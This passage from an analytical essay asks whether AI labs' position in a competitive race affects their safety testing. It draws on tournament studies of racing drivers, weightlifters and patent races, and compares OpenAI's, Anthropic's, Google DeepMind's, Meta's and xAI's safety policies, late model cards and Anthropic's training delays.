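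Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, studied NASCAR stock car racing after it introduced a playoff in which the top drivers compete for the title. Playoff races had more accidents. In the races before the playoff, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than points did. If companies behave similarly, losing first place in a public ranking could alarm a lab's managers even when the difference in scores is tiny, as may have happened when Altman declared a code red.

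### Weightlifters and their rank

Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so a researcher can see how much risk they meant to take as well as whether they succeeded. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used these announcements to study 3,763 competitors at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two types of lift. A heavier lift earns a better score if it succeeds but is more likely to fail.

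Because strong athletes choose heavier weights and also rank higher, Genakos and Pagliero compared each athlete's choices within a competition as their rank changed. They found that athletes took the least risk in first place and progressively more down to sixth. Below sixth the extra risk shrank, and from about eighteenth place it had disappeared.

The best estimate is that athletes attempt the most extra weight in sixth place, at least 1.8 kg more than when in first, or about half of the usual increase between attempts. Simpler analyses give a difference of 0.7 to 0.9 kg. The two largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place (0.4 kg), where an athlete just misses gold, and between third and fourth (0.2 kg), where an athlete just misses any medal. Athletes thus seem to take the most risk when a better place is valuable and still within reach.

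This evidence supports a limited version of the lagging hypothesis, in which a follower takes risks as long as it can still catch up. Stafford and colleagues propose a similar theory, in which capable but desperate laggards are the most dangerous and hopeless ones give up. The evidence fits the close-race hypothesis less well, which predicts that a leader also takes more risks when the race is close.

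But Genakos and Pagliero measured rank, and a leader may be ahead by one kilogram or ten. Their results did not fundamentally change when they allowed for the distance to the nearest rivals. So rank matters separately from distance, but this doesn't show that athletes with a narrow lead behave like those with a comfortable one.

They also found that athletes near the top were more likely to fail at a given weight. The same athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first, perhaps because leaders feel more pressure. A lab whose staff worked under similar pressure might test badly even if no one had decided to cut corners.

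### Effort in a patent race

In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's race theory in a laboratory. Participants decided how much to invest in a multi-stage patent race. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but people generally invested more as they progressed, so the tie may not have been the reason.

The gap between players mostly didn't affect investment in the way the theory predicted. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

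Although the experiment measured effort rather than safety, it weakens the case for the close-race hypothesis, which rests partly on the idea that racers try hardest when they are level. If people don't adjust their effort to the gap between them as theory predicts, they may not adjust their precautions that way either.

### Why do the contests disagree?

The studies measure position differently, and they also measure different kinds of risk.

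| Study | Measure of position | Risky choice | Where risk was greatest | Hypothesis it fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Steps ahead or behind | Faster, unsafe development | Behind, if both had just played Safe | Lagging, weakly |
| Bothner and colleagues | Rivals close enough to overtake | Driving that ends in a crash | Just ahead of several rivals | Close race |
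| Genakos and Pagliero | Rank | A heavier lift | Around sixth place | Lagging, while catching up is possible |
| Zizzo | Gap between players | None; it measured investment | Not applicable | Neither |

A weightlifter who attempts a heavier weight gains only if the lift succeeds, whereas a lab that shortens a test is certain to save time. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) describes this second kind of risk as an action that improves performance immediately but may lead to a large loss.

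Aggressive driving involves the same trade-off, since a driver who refuses to brake keeps a place at once but may crash. The evidence from motor racing is therefore more relevant to shortened safety tests than the evidence from weightlifting, and it favours the close-race hypothesis. The AI race experiment is relevant too, because unsafe development brings a certain gain in speed and a possible loss. The experiment's main weakness is that a laggard who stayed behind could never suffer the loss.

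Contestants sometimes take risks that don't help them. In *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), participants competed in tournaments where the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took significantly less risk when the experimenters stopped telling them what the winners had chosen, and also when there were fewer contestants.

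People may cut corners because they see winners do it. Neither race hypothesis allows for this, since both treat corner-cutting as a sensible response to the gap. The strongest result in the AI race experiment, that players tended to follow their rival's last move, also supports this explanation. If labs behave the same way, they may copy one another's short testing windows, as the model of Han and colleagues also suggests.

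### Can players stand in for companies?

In a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, Genakos compared athletes with businesses, giving the example of a drug company that falls behind in a patent race and starts exploring riskier projects. Genakos and Pagliero cite some evidence for this from finance. Two studies from the 1990s found that mutual funds with poor results by mid-year then made their investments more volatile. However, the funds were again gambling on a better result rather than cutting back on safety.

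Low stakes alone can't explain why people respond to their position. Small stakes are an obvious objection to the AI race experiment, where participants earned a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes and could win a bonus of up to £5, so carelessness cost them little. But weightlifters competing for Olympic medals also took more risk when they were somewhat behind.

A more important difference is that a company isn't one person. OpenAI has staff whose job is to find dangers, and they reportedly asked for more time before GPT-4o's launch. A person playing alone has no safety team to consult or overrule. An organisation with a strong safety team might resist competitive pressure better than a single player, though one whose leaders have promised growth to investors might resist it less well.

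In the experiment, a player's setback could harm only that player. Fernández Domingos and Han list this as a limitation, since real safety failures can also harm other companies and the public. A lab in any position can skimp on testing and leave others to bear some of the harm, so leaders and laggards may differ less among companies than among players.

Players also learned after every round whether their rival had chosen Safe or Unsafe, and could respond to a Safe choice with one of their own. Labs sometimes get that chance when a rival makes a public promise, as when Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators in 2026. After an ordinary launch, a lab knows at once that its rival has released a model, but may wait months to learn how the rival tested it, as with GPT-4o. A lab that copies its rivals may therefore match their speed without knowing whether they cut corners on testing.

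## Do other labs, and the labs' written policies, tie safety to what rivals do?

Labs seldom learn in time how a rival tested its model, but two labs have written policies that tie their own precautions to what rivals do. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic's promise to hold back a very powerful model applies only while Anthropic has a significant lead.

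### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the policy of December 2023. It has a short section on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what is already in the world. If another developer released a model that could help novices make a known biological weapon, and did little to stop them, anyone whom ChatGPT refused could use that model instead. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent less harm, and OpenAI could "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in that area.

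OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" what the rival had done. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

Two labs with this rule couldn't push each other into weaker and weaker safeguards, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But against a rival with no safeguards, almost any safeguard would be stricter, and the only real limit left is OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk. Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, was among those who responded.

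The clause depends on how a rival behaves, not on how close it is. A careless lab could trigger it even if OpenAI were well ahead, provided that lab's model had reached the High or Critical level, while a careful competitor one week behind would not. So the clause fits neither race hypothesis well. It is more like how players behaved in the AI race experiment, where they tended to follow a rival's unsafe move with one of their own.

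It also concerns safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, and doesn't permit OpenAI to shorten its tests. One less conspicuous part of the framework probably matters more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. Rivals' releases can therefore influence an ordinary launch decision, and OpenAI doesn't promise to disclose how much weight it gave them.

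The framework also changes what counts as normal testing. OpenAI says advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it needs tests that suit the faster pace. Every covered model goes through automated tests. Slower work, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, is part of "deep dives", which the advisory group may request if it wants more evidence. OpenAI published the framework four days after the Financial Times reported that its testing had become shorter and less thorough. OpenAI could follow the new policy fully and still do much less human testing than it did for GPT-4, so the policy is now a less demanding standard for judging whether the company cuts corners.

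### Does the clause still stand?

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to rate Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and linked to the company's April 2025 announcement, which includes a shorter version of the adjustment clause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement framework by 1 December, so the clause probably still applies.

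OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, though it did not promise to. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. OpenAI did set out stronger safeguards for Astra, but it had to work out what a Critical model required when it already had one.

There is no sign that OpenAI has used the adjustment clause, and it would have to announce doing so. In August 2026 it instead tightened its safeguards.

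### What a significant lead means to Anthropic

Anthropic used to make a simpler promise that didn't depend on what other labs were doing. Its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had to stop if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

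Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise based on what it expected rivals to do.

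The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix lists three promises that depend on competitors. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the first promise applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

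Anthropic has in effect announced that it will guarantee a delay when it is far ahead but not when the race is close. This resembles what Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race predicts, where a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The match is incomplete, because the close-race hypothesis also implies that a lab far behind will be careful, and Anthropic's promise is no stronger when it is far behind than when it is level. Anthropic would not necessarily rush if the promise lapsed, though. Since April it has made clear that it may pause in other circumstances too, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

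Anthropic doesn't specify how large a significant lead is. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The promise will seldom apply if a significant lead has to be longer than that. Even if a few months is enough, Anthropic would still need clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which it can only guess at.

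The promise also covers only models well beyond today's ordinary chatbots. "Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI's help with research has dramatically accelerated progress. The second test requires progress twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Anthropic may be close to meeting that test. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI. But METR's estimate covers only one kind of task and uses as its baseline a year in which AI was already helping.

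The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments for their safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay its models if necessary. If even one of these competitors is careless, the promise doesn't apply. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in a personal newsletter, Tech Trenches recalls calling an earlier Anthropic pledge "a pledge that never has to be kept". That pledge depended on every rival doing the same. The third promise is easier to trigger but weaker. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

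### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind included a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It reasoned that some precautions do little for society unless every relevant lab takes them, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. Like OpenAI's clause, this condition responds to a rival's conduct, but it is looser because Google DeepMind didn't promise to announce a change or to stay stricter than that rival.

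Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, ties safety to rivals indirectly. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's public model could already do so, Meta's would add less danger, and Meta could rate it as less dangerous. A lab that is behind will seldom have a model that enables anything unique, so this test is least strict for labs that are behind. That resembles the lagging hypothesis, but the lagging hypothesis is about a lab with less to lose, whereas under Meta's test the added danger may really be smaller.

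xAI's risk management framework of 2025 leaves room for judgment of another kind. It allows for releasing a model that could be misused for hacking if the model would help defenders more than attackers. A lab could make that argument from any position in the race.

| Policy | Trigger | Effect | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, adjustment clause | A rival's High or Critical model lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Rival's conduct |
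| OpenAI, baseline risk | Rivals already offer models with similar dangers | Rivals' models influence the decision on safeguards | Rival's conduct |
| Anthropic, first promise | Clear evidence of a significant lead | Anthropic must delay an unsafe model | Close race |
| Anthropic, second promise | All relevant rivals are careful | Anthropic must match them, with delays if necessary | Rival's conduct |
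| Google DeepMind | Other labs don't adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind may not adopt them either | Rival's conduct |
| Meta | A rival's model already enables the same attack | Meta may rate its model as less dangerous | Lagging, in part |

Most of these clauses tie safety to what rivals do, and only Anthropic's first promise ties it to how far ahead a lab is. But companies write policies partly to persuade regulators and the public. A company can defend lower safeguards much more easily by pointing to a reckless competitor than by admitting that the race is close, so managers may respond to a close race more often than their policies suggest.

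On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic called for standards that would apply to everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that caution shouldn't put a company at a disadvantage, and says one of OpenAI's 2026 training pauses came "at a real competitive cost". In an essay published the same day, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing and a ban on training or releasing models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

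### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But within days Google let people without a subscription use the model, so the "experimental" release wasn't limited to a small number of users. While the card was still missing, Fortune reported that its absence broke promises Google had made to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and a fuller report later in April.

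Google was a close second when it prepared this launch, which gave it the top score on Epoch's index by about two points. Both race hypotheses predict some haste from a lab in that position. Google's explanation might also be true, in which case the card was missing because of when Google decided the paperwork was due, not because it hurried.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to check. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, together with a revised version of its risk policy.

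xAI came from further behind than Google. Its previous model, Grok 3, scored about eight points below OpenAI's o3, or roughly seven months of progress at the recent rate. Grok 4 then came within a point of OpenAI's best model. A lab that has been well behind and publishes nothing about its tests fits the lagging hypothesis better than the close-race one. However, xAI was also a young company with less of a reputation for safety to protect, and it might have published as little if it had been leading.

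### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic waited longer with Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to everyone at once. Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches quotes the post while criticising the company. Outsiders can't confirm the lead because they couldn't use the model. But by June, Epoch's scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were within a point of each other, which is at least consistent with Amodei's account.

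Both race hypotheses predict that a leader several months ahead will be careful. They differ on what happens as the lead shrinks, and the Mythos case is ambiguous on that point. One reading is that Anthropic kept waiting even as its lead shrank, which counts somewhat against the close-race hypothesis. Another is that it released its models in June because little of the lead remained, as that hypothesis predicts. Only the company's own discussions could show which reading is right.

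On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work fell short. Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable ones during its first 14 days, except for safety and security work.

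Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. But Anthropic had told prospective shareholders in October that it had delayed such training by more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. Anthropic's best model was then three points ahead of OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis' index, so Anthropic slowed down while narrowly in the lead and with no recent failure of its own to fix. That fits the lagging hypothesis better than the close-race hypothesis. The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm, at least with investors. According to WPXI, its shares rose 15.9% that day, though index funds were buying them at the same time.

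### Why a late report isn't a short test

The dates of Google's and xAI's model cards don't show how long either company tested, because a lab can test a model for two months and take another month to write up the results, or test for a few days and publish on time. OpenAI published o3's system card with the model, yet some of o3's testers complained that they had less than a week. GPT-4o's final tests were also short, but its system card was late.

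Late reports are harmful in themselves, because people use a model for weeks before outsiders can look for gaps in its testing. A delay may also mean that the tests were unfinished at launch, or only that nobody had been told to write the report, and outsiders can't tell which.

To compare labs, researchers would need the dates on which each group of testers received the version the lab released, or one very close to it, and started and stopped work, as well as the hours they spent. A list of the tests the lab had planned but not finished would help distinguish efficient testing from testing cut short.

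The most useful record for studying whether a lab's position in the race affects its safety testing would be a list of each planned launch date, when it changed and why. Researchers could then see whether the date moved after a rival's announcement and whether safety staff had asked for more time. They would need these records for quiet launches as well as notorious ones, and from labs in different positions in the race.

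OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for a release, but not how long the tests took. Anthropic plans to have an outside party check roughly once a year whether it followed its own procedures. Neither measure would show that a lab had brought a launch forward by two weeks, unless the lab also let the reviewers see its old schedules.
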